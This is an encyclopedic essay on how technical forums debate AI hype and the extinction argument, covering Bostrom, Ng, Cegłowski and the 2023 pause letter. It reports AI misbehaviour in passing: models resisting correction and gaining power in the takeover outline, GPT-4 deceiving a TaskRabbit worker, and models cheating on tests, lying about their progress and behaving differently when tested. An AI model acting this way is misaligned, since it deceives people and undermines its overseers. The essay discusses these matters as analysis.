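# AI hype, fear and the extinction argument in technical online communities

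## Forums, hype and the extinction argument

Technical online communities are forums where programmers, machine-learning researchers and AI enthusiasts discuss AI. The best known are Hacker News, LessWrong, a few subreddits and parts of X. Their members argued about whether AI could kill everyone well before most newspapers covered the question. Some members build the systems they argue about, and journalists often read these forums to learn what people in the field think.

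Much of the discussion concerns hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. Hype can be hopeful or fearful, and it can turn out to be right, since the definition depends on what people knew at the time. The extinction argument holds that AI much more capable than humans could escape control and kill everyone. People on these forums often complain that this argument is also hype.

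### The extinction argument in outline

People have put the argument in many forms, but most versions need five claims.

1. Developers will eventually build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some people expect recursive self-improvement to hurry this along: AI improves AI, so that each generation speeds up work on the next.
2. Some of these systems will act as agents. They will pursue goals over long periods and revise their plans without a person approving each step.
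3. Developers do not know how to solve alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Intelligence does not supply good goals by itself, and a system could be very good at reaching an end that nobody wanted.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and stays switched on. A misaligned system would therefore have reason to resist correction and gain power.
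5. A system that outthinks people in nearly every field would win the resulting contest. People would die because they were in the way, or because the system used up what they need to live.

People dispute all five. Those who doubt that superintelligence is coming often doubt that intelligence is a single quantity engineers can keep increasing, or they expect progress to stall. Sceptics about agents used to argue that language models predict text, and some called them "spicy autocorrect". That objection has weakened as developers have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks. On goals, optimists argue that a model picks up roughly human values from human writing and feedback, and that engineers can fix faults as they find them. Their opponents answer that feedback rewards only the behaviour people can see, so training might equally produce a system that behaves well only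 when observed.

The claim about gaining power began as reasoning about what an ideal planner would do, and critics object that real systems need not resemble ideal planners. Critics also have a more practical objection to the claim that humans would lose. A system would need factories, laboratories and human helpers, all of which are slow and give people chances to notice and step in. Defenders usually reply that a system clever enough to win would know to wait before acting.

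In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examine the quarrel between researchers who work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and those who work on extinction risk. They treat the two camps as stereotypes and warn that many people fit neither. They trace the quarrel partly to a disagreement about likelihood. The extinction camp thinks developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the other camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil. Disputes over funding, regulation and good faith follow from this disagreement. This difference explains much about the tone of forum arguments, because someone who puts the chance near zero will naturally look for another reason people keep talking about it, such as money or status.

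Modest differences on each claim also produce large differences in the final probability. If someone gives each of the five claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent. Forum users call a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe their p(doom), and opponents call people with high numbers "doomers". The multiplication is a little unfair to the doomers, since it covers only one route to disaster, and anyone can shrink the product by splitting the story into more uncertain steps.

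Critics of the extinction argument have mostly made their case in blog posts, opinion columns and posts on X and LinkedIn, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out, and academics have paid those criticisms much less attention. The quality of the criticisms varies as a result. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who call AI-safety advocates neo-Luddites or founders of a new religion, and classes much of this as attacks on character. One has to read the forums to learn how programmers answer the extinction argument.

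### The communities

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from LessWrong and from the mailing lists and blog where its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote earlier. In the 1990s futurists discussed life extension, nanotechnology and thinking machines on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who posted there, started his own list, SL4, in the early 2000s. The name stands for "shock level four", and the list was for people whom no prediction about the future could startle. From 2006 he wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong as a forum for "rationalists", people who study how to reason better.

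LessWrong's readers now include many alignment researchers, some of whom work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The site rewards length, explicit probabilities and a willingness to say what would change one's mind. Votes from established users count for more than votes from newcomers. Readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can mark it as well argued but wrong.

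New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes LessWrong as a community that spent years obsessing over one thing, and adds that this does not make its members wrong. It does make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who reads the extinction argument there and finds it silly has little reason to stay. (The same goes for sceptics' forums, of course.)

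Hacker News has a different audience. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, launched the site in 2007 as Startup News, and Y Combinator still owns it. Programmers and startup founders post links to whatever interests them, and readers tend to reward commenters who have tried the technology and can say where it failed. This habit works well for judging claims about existing software but less well for the extinction argument, which concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so a bug in today's model does little to settle it.

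Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators and customs. Researchers, engineers and students use r/MachineLearning to discuss papers, failed replications and conference reviewing, and they have little patience with posts that read like press releases. r/singularity is named after a hypothetical point past which AI improves too fast for people to predict what follows. It attracts enthusiasts, and news of upcoming models and cryptic hints from lab employees are popular there.

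r/LocalLLaMA grew up in 2023 around LLaMA, a language model from Meta whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people could run on their own computers. Its users prize what they can download and test. Many of them distrust warnings from companies that keep their own models closed, since rules based on those warnings could take the hobby away.

Reddit also hosted r/SneerClub, a forum for making fun of LessWrong. Its regulars, who often knew the material very well, collected posts they found pompous or bigoted and competed to mock them. In 2023, many of them moved to an independent site, awful.systems, during a protest against Reddit's management.

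These groups meet on X, formerly Twitter, where lab employees, founders, academics and critics post under their own names. Their posts are usually a few sentences long, and readers may never have seen the longer arguments behind them. The site favors posts that get responses.

### How a post rises

Hacker News sorts its front page by a score, which the published code calculates like this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{points} - 1)^{0.8}}{(\text{hours} + 2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

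Points are upvotes, and the formula subtracts one to remove the submitter's own. Every story eventually sinks because the exponent on time is larger than the exponent on points. Leaving penalties aside, a story with 101 points after 2 hours scores $100^{0.8} / 4^{1.8}$, or about 3.3. A story with 301 points after 10 hours scores $300^{0.8} / 12^{1.8}$, or about 1.1, and would need about 1,185 points to match the newer story. An earlier version of the code penalized age less, dividing plain points by time to the power 1.4, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). Under that rule, the newer story's score would have been only about 1.5 times the older one's.

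A story's first hours matter a great deal, because a few quick votes move it to where more people see it and vote for it. Luck plays a large part in this. One story was posted three times within two days, and the first two posts received six upvotes in total, while the third received 437.

Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, tested the formula on the live site by recording the top 60 stories every minute for several days. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted. The exceptions consistently ranked lower, which suggested that the site was penalizing them. They made up about 20 percent of the stories on the front page and 38 percent of those on the second, more than Shirriff had expected. The Hacker News FAQ lists possible causes, including user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, and moderator action. A flag is a reader's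 report that a story does not belong on the site. Stories have no downvote button, so flagging is the main way for a reader to push one down.

The penalty on heated threads matters most for arguments about AI. In the published code, it starts once a story has more than 20 comments and more comments than points, and it multiplies the score by $(\text{points}/\text{comments})^2$. Shirriff found that on the live site it started at 40 comments, and suspected that the ratio was cubed rather than squared. If the two-hour-old story with 101 points had 150 comments, squaring the ratio would cut its score from 3.3 to about 1.5, and cubing it would cut the score to about 1.0, below that of the ten-hour-old story it had outscored three to one. Shirriff watched one story drop from 5th place to 22nd the moment it reached 40 comments.

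Those measurements date from 2013, and the details may well have changed. Users have long suspected that the site deliberately buries particular topics. The user edwintorok started the 2014 thread *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* with a link to an article accusing the site of burying social issues. Someone replying for the site blamed flags and the detector for voting rings, groups of people who upvote one another's posts, but admitted that the site had once applied a weak penalty to stories about the US National Security Agency to stop follow-ups from clogging the front page. Shirriff's article fell off the front page minutes after reaching it, and Shirriff later heard that the voting-ring detector had misfired.

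A story about extinction risk may vanish from Hacker News's front page because it bored readers or because it provoked so much argument that the site's filters demoted it. Measurements of the forum's mood based on its front page therefore also reflect this filtering.

Reddit also ranks posts by both votes and age. In the code that the company published for years, ten times as many votes offset 12.5 hours of age. X estimates how likely each user is to like, repost or reply to a post, weights each reaction, and sorts the main feed by the total. In the code that X released in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A flood of comments therefore tends to push a story down on Hacker News and push a post up on X, so the same claim about extinction can disappear from Hacker News in an afternoon and spread on X for days. People may also find a claim more plausible simply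 because they keep seeing it, an effect that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade.

### What promises do

Sociologists of technology study what happens after people start to believe a promise, in a field called the sociology of expectations. A standard reference is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown and colleagues, but its main idea is older. In *Promising technology* (1993), Van Lente followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television, and argued that promises turn into requirements.

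Typically, an engineer says that a technology will soon do something valuable, and a funder finds this plausible and pays for the work. Rivals hear about the money and start their own projects to avoid falling behind. By then other people's budgets and jobs depend on the promise, and the engineer has to deliver or explain the delay. Nerlich (2017) quotes a founding article of the field, in which expectations attract allies and help to build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". All of this can happen even if the promise is false. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter especially before a technology reaches the market, when it has yet to show its value and somebody has to keep investing.

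*How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a loop in which trillions of dollars of AI investment depend on hype and also increase it. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, one of the researchers in that discussion, stresses that some people have more power than others to start hype. A chief executive's forecast reaches regulators and investors in a way that an ordinary forum user's does not, and journalists who want clicks help spread it.

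A warning is also an expectation, and it can attract donations, researchers and government attention in much the same way. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies this idea to claims of extinction, which it classes as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. It argues that these claims concentrate control and reinforce calls for unregulated progress. Attention is limited, so extinction claims could well overshadow urgent problems, but showing this would take evidence about where money and attention went. The paper's point about regulation is harder to accept, because many people who make the extinction argument ask governments to slow or stop AI development.

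### The hype cycle

Forum users often describe AI's ups and downs with a chart from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. The chart, introduced by Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn in 1995, plots expectations against time. The curve starts at a breakthrough, the "technology trigger", climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and falls into a "trough of disillusionment". It then recovers along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary profitable use. Fenn first meant the chart as a warning to buyers. Gartner now presents it as a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", and clients use it to decide how early to invest.

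The chart has done poorly when researchers have checked it. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared the charts for three of these (tidal power, solar cells and a type of coal-gasification plant) with counts of news articles and search requests, and concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach. They urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could work from quantities.

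In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. On this evidence, many technologies do not follow the curve. They would keep the looser idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, and look for those patterns within ordinary models of a technology's life cycle, without assuming that every technology shows them.

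Saying that AI is "at the peak" or "in the trough" of the hype cycle is a forecast that enthusiasm will fall or recover, but the chart is not evidence for either forecast. A collapse in enthusiasm also would not show how capable the technology will be in twenty years, which is what the extinction argument depends on.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. The term means criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings.

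Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, cautions campaigners against repeating exaggerated claims about software that supposedly reads a person's emotions, criminal tendencies or sexuality from data such as a photograph of the face. The company Faception, for instance, claims to predict from a facial image whether someone is a terrorist. A critic who warns that such a product will expose everyone's secrets helps to advertise it. Sharma would rather campaigners said that the product cannot work. Even complaints about bias can make it seem credible, because they suggest that a fairer version would be sound.

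Vinsel applied the idea to AI extinction as a guest on the Motherboard podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. In a later essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that critical academics give more attention to the latest hyped technology than to technologies already hurting people.

The term "criti-hype" is useful, but it settles less than its users sometimes suppose, because repeating a seller's claim in a criticism is a fault only if the claim is exaggerated. Researchers can test the claims behind emotion-reading software, and they have repeatedly found against the theory that a facial expression corresponds uniformly to an inner state. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a superintelligence that does not exist yet. If the companies are right about where their work is heading, a warning based on their claims is not criti-hype. Bristow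 and colleagues list "criti-hype" among the names that people worried about extinction say they get instead of an argument, and the complaint is fair whenever the person using the word does not say which of the argument's claims is false. A charge of fear marketing, the alleged practice of advertising a product's power by warning of its danger, is different because it concerns motives.

Jascha Bareis, a political scientist at the University of Fribourg, told Hendrix that criticising a sensational claim also gives it a platform and draws attention away from older, less dramatic problems. On a feed that uses reply counts to rank posts, every rebuttal helps spread the original post.

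## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its critics among programmers, 2014–2016

LessWrong's regulars had argued about superintelligence for years before most programmers encountered the idea. Many first encountered it in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The book presented the argument in academic form, with footnotes and a university press as its publisher. It also made the names of two of its claims widely known: the orthogonality thesis (a very intelligent system could have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (most goals give a system reason to gain power). The usual illustration is the "paperclip maximizer", a system that runs a paperclip factory and kills everyone because it can use their atoms and has no reason to spare them.

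On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (both tweets reprinted in Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, users retweeted and favorited the first tweet thousands of times. The book did not go on sale in the United States until 1 September, so few of them can have read it. The physicist Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings before Musk and gave more that December.

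People who had worked on the problem for longer tried to tone this down. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. It argued that research should begin early because the work would take decades. It said the worry was that human extinction would be a side effect of something else, and denied that machines would "wake up" and want to kill people.

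In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, released an open letter after a private conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists over 70 early signatories, including Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main American AI society. By the time Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) printed it in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, nearly 7,000 people had signed. The letter asked for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, in fields from law to computer security, and did not mention extinction, so a signature showed little more than support for research.

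The letter did make it harder to say that no serious researcher cared. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger popular with LessWrong's readers, complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that the standard objection kept changing. In 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone other than internet crackpots believed in the risk, and once Hawking and Musk did, people said that real AI researchers did not. He answered with a list of researchers who did, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that many people would not accept that it had happened.

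Musk's warnings do not seem to have made tweets about AI gloomy. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, counted emotional words in about 200,000 tweets from February 2017 with hashtags such as #ai and #bigdata, and found positive emotion 65 percent stronger than negative. Thirty "AI influencers" from a list by IBM were more negative than other users but still mostly positive. That comparison is shaky because the researchers collected the influencers' whole timelines, and marketers often use #bigdata. Some newcomers to the field were less cheerful. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, described a "persistent sense of unease" that had built up over two years of getting interested in AI.

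### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had more standing with programmers than Musk or Hawking. He had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and many programmers had taken his online course. In February 2015 he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work on it productively now. Ng, whose more immediate concern was jobs, repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

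LessWrong users criticized the joke in the 2015 thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One commenter pointed out that Ng was rejecting two ideas, that dangerous AI was near and that it would turn evil as in Hollywood films, and had not clearly addressed orthogonality. Bostrom had made neither claim Ng rejected. The commenter also noticed a better objection in the interview, that Ng could see no open problem to work on.

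That was reasonable to say in early 2015, but it dated quickly. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of faults that engineers could study in ordinary machine-learning systems, such as a cleaning robot that earns its reward without cleaning. The comparison with Mars is also flawed. A later reply, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), points out that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. It suggests a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

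Ng supported his long timescale with machine translation. Systems at Baidu and other companies had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, and still translated worse than people who had read far less. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to neural networks the following year, and large language models now translate well enough for most everyday purposes. Ng was right that machines learn differently from people, and the models still need vastly more text than any person reads, but this didn't hold the technology back for as long as he expected. He remained unconvinced of the danger in 2023.

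### The poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what experts thought with a one-question survey. The AI society AAAI sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and then read: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

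Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent (six people) chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

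The survey had not asked about threats, which was the main complaint in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was astonished to find his answer used as evidence that he was not worried. He and Dafoe noted that the same figures would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

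They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. When to start work depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far off superintelligence is. If superintelligence is 40 years off and alignment takes 30 years to solve, work has to start within 10. Nobody in 2016 knew either number, and a sceptic could fairly reply that early work might be wasted if it concerned the wrong kind of machine.

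Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to say "never", as a quarter of the fellows had, but it is poor evidence about AI because many technologies that experts dismissed did fail.

Their own survey evidence was weaker than they suggested. They cited Bostrom's poll of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Someone who expected mass unemployment but no deaths could have given that answer. Neither poll measured how many experts thought extinction likely, and researchers asked about this more directly in later surveys.

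Etzioni replied on 2 November. He stood by the value of his data and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. All three agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

The fellows who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right, because no system met Bostrom's definition when that period ended in March 2026. AI still changed a great deal. The most celebrated AI system at the time of the survey was AlphaGo, which could only play Go, and ten years later programmers were handing whole projects to AI agents.

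Etzioni had earlier argued that a program can be intelligent without acting on its own. In the LessWrong thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one commenter admitted that the link between intelligence and autonomy needed a more rigorous defence. AI agents have since weakened Etzioni's argument also, because companies now build in the autonomy that customers pay for.

### Cegłowski on the premises

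Programmers still link to a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Boing Boing (2016) shared it in December, and a Hacker News thread that month drew 580 comments.

Cegłowski set out Bostrom's argument as six premises: minds exist; they consist of ordinary matter; minds far smarter than human ones are possible; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were. Matthew Gray thought this mostly fair in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which he wrote for MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. But he corrected the last premise, because Bostrom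 says only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals.

Cegłowski then attacked the premises with eleven short arguments, many of them jokes with a serious point. One was that nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can keep growing. Another was that a mind much smarter than ours might sink into despair. Gray replied that the danger does not depend on how intelligence is defined. Human brains evolved for life in small ancestral groups, yet people use them to build submarines and particle accelerators, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general. A machine with more of those abilities would be formidable. This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, but it does not show how far such abilities can rise. AI's later progress has been very uneven, which gives some support to Cegłowski's suspicion that intelligence is not a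 single quantity.

Other arguments held that intelligence has limits in the physical world. Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and Einstein's physics would not have helped him force one in. In the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were eating farmers' crops. Gray answered that software with an internet connection can trade shares, send email and hire people, so it could get a cat into a carrier by paying someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. People are also much easier to persuade than cats, because they understand language. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4, with some help from human testers, had got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a website's anti-robot test by claiming to have poor eyesight. That is far from defeating humanity, but lacking a body no longer looks like much of a barrier.

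Cegłowski argued against orthogonality on the grounds that complex minds probably have complex motives. He suggested that a real paperclip maximizer might write poems about paperclips or argue about them on Reddit. He also mentioned a brilliant former roommate who spent his days playing World of Warcraft. Gray's counterexample was corporations, which organise thousands of people in complicated ways to pursue the simple aim of profit. He added that complex motives need not be kind ones, and that no company has a commercial reason to build a lazy machine.

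Neither Bostrom nor Cegłowski described the systems that came next. Large language models usually understand what a request means, so they are not much like the literal-minded genie Cegłowski was mocking. But they sometimes cheat on the tests their developers use to reward them. Cegłowski was right that the paperclip story was a poor guide to what engineers would build, but his idea that complexity would make a mind harmless has much less support.

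His most technical argument was about machine learning in 2016. He said that progress came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and that such a network had no part anyone could keep tweaking to make it smarter, short of retraining it on more data. The first claim described the next decade very well, but with the second he underestimated where this approach would lead. It produced models that write code, and developers now use them to help build their successors. This self-improvement is slower than the kind Bostrom's critics were attacking. Models don't rewrite themselves in a few days. People still decide what to train, and each large training run takes a great deal of time and hardware.

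He also argued that an AI would need a long childhood among people. Gray replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has 100,000 consultations in 20 years. By Gray's estimate, Britain's National Health Service reaches that number in 3.6 hours, so a year of its records would contain about 2,400 such careers, or nearly 50,000 years of experience. Records convey less than treating patients does, but Gray was right that machines could learn from many people's experience at once, and language models have done much the same with text.

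One of the eleven arguments supports Bostrom's case. Cegłowski asked how programmers who "can't even build a secure webcam" could expect to program ethics into a machine on the first try, but Bostrom feared precisely that they would fail. Gray agreed that nobody should try, and hoped instead for systems with limited tasks that tolerate mistakes.

Gray ended by listing beliefs that would change his mind if they proved false. Two have since been tested to some extent. He believed that companies would have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents, and they did. He also believed that self-improvement could compound, with doubling times closer to weeks than years. That is still disputed, and much of the argument over how suddenly disaster could arrive depends on it.

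### Religion 2.0

In the rest of the talk, Cegłowski asked what the idea does to the people who believe it. He imagined visitors in robes and beads who come to the door and make an airtight case that a UFO will arrive in two years. They win if you judge them by their reasoning, which he called the "inside view", but they are plainly a cult if you judge them by their robes and remote compound, the "outside view".

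He thought belief in AI risk looked bad from outside. The believers multiplied tiny probabilities by astronomical stakes, and they said that everyone had to act at once and that they needed money. They expected to build a being with the powers of God, which let atheists have "the comforts of faith", and he counted four ways in which superintelligence offered immortality. He called all this "Religion 2.0". Some ideas from LessWrong, such as Roko's basilisk, did look a lot like theology.

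Gray replied that a useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. A heckler can insult a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 just as easily as one who says it is 5. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and the way to tell them apart is to look at the results.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes it possible to say how much the likeness to religion should count:

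$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{likeness})}{P(\text{no danger} \mid \text{likeness})} = \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})} \times \frac{P(\text{likeness} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{likeness} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

Suppose someone initially gives the danger a 10 percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a false claim about the end of the world attracts quasi-religious followers 90 percent of the time, and a true one 60 percent of the time. Seeing such followers then multiplies the odds by two thirds, which lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 7. The figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result, because a real threat to everyone's life would also attract zealots, fundraisers and people who long to be heroes.

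The outside view is more useful to people who cannot judge the arguments for themselves. Cegłowski admitted that he was easily persuaded, and he borrowed Scott Alexander's idea that such a person may be wise to distrust any brilliant argument for a strange conclusion. Gray's advice to "wade into the messy inside-view arguments" does not help someone who cannot evaluate them. That person can reasonably keep in mind that past predictions of the end of the world were wrong.

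The outside view depends on what one chooses to look at. Gray named Russell, Legg, Geoffrey Hinton and others as evidence that the idea looked respectable. Commenters on Alexander's blog had already argued over this kind of evidence. One, Harald K, said that people who expect superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars become astrophysicists. Alexander answered that if critics reject AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they have nobody left to trust. Another commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy.

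The comparison with God also exaggerates what Bostrom claimed. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic, points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. The movement has also produced some sceptical literature of its own, which few sects do. For example, AI Impacts, a group that takes the risk seriously, lists gaps in the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

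Cegłowski was more convincing when he predicted how believers would behave. He said people who feared an AI takeover would start to act out their own fantasy of one, gathering money and influence to get there first. His example was Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator and had co-founded OpenAI the year before. Several of the companies now racing to build superintelligence were indeed founded by people who said they feared it. That is a good reason to watch those founders closely, but it does not make the technology less dangerous.

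He also called AI risk "string theory for programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". With newer technology, researchers can now test whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it notices a test, but they can still learn little from these experiments about a machine far smarter than themselves.

### The objections ten years later

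In 2024 the Hacker News user evilcat1337 posted *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, an article for the book's anniversary. The thread was small, with 47 points, but commenters repeated several of the old objections. One called the book "delusional" and complained of its "loosely-defined terms". Another compared it to philosophers' arguments about omnipotence, which define a thing and then assume that it exists. A third said that every example of the danger they could find gave the AI godlike powers. The user ben_w replied to the second commenter that he could not guess Garry Kasparov's next move in a chess game but would still expect Kasparov to win.

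Several readers said that corporations were already superintelligences with bad goals. "Profit is just another paperclip," one wrote. They meant this as a reason to worry about companies first, but in saying it they conceded Bostrom's point that a powerful system can pursue a goal that harms people. Corporations are also a milder case than the AI Bostrom described, because they consist of people, who need air and food and can refuse orders.

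Only one commenter still made Ng's objection, arguing that the recent progress did not bring superintelligence close. Some said that language models were the wrong kind of thing, "glorified autocomplete". Others said that events had turned out better than Bostrom feared, with slow progress, many competitors and easy alignment. One dismissed AI safety as "fear mongering to shut up the Luddites".

When thoughtpeddler (2026) reposted Cegłowski's talk to Hacker News in June 2026, many readers criticized its arguments about the premises. One called the cat argument "hilariously bad", saying that every cat owner eventually gets the cat into the carrier, mostly by being smarter than the cat. Another wrote that the argument from actual AI "didn't age well". When one user suggested that AI had proved easier to align than people feared, someone replied that current models flatter their users, lie about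 their progress and change their behaviour when they detect a test.

The religion argument still had admirers. One reader said he often sent people to the essay when they talked about AI as if it were the God of Abraham, although another had only ever heard that comparison from sceptics. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again that month. The argument is about believers, so it does not go out of date when the models improve, which helps to explain why people still repeat it after giving up on the argument about the cat.

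## The pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

Programmers who read Cegłowski's talk in 2016 were arguing about machines nobody knew how to build. By the spring of 2023 many of them were using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT at work, and on 14 March the company released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Over the next eleven weeks, people who feared where AI was heading published an open letter, an article in *Time* and a one-sentence statement, and one of the founders of the field left Google. Most of the letter's signatories wanted a six-month delay, while Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centres. People on the forums often argued as if everyone had asked for the same thing.

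### The letter and the article in *Time*

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the milder letter of 2015, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. It asked the labs to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and to train more powerful systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". Other AI research could continue. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). They included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. At first anyone could type in a name, and somebody signed as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with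 the letter.

The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans, so signing it did not show which of these a person feared. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, interviewed early signatories and had each one approve the account of his or her views. Wired reported that August that relatively few of the signatories the pair interviewed saw a looming threat to humanity, and that many had not expected a pause.

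Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, signed with reservations. He wondered what would count as "more powerful than GPT-4", and how anyone would know, since OpenAI had not published the model's architecture or training data. Others suspected the signatories' motives. Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would fall mainly on OpenAI and give its rivals time to catch up. That was a fair suspicion about Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month, but it does not explain the signatures of academics like Russell, who were not developing rival models.

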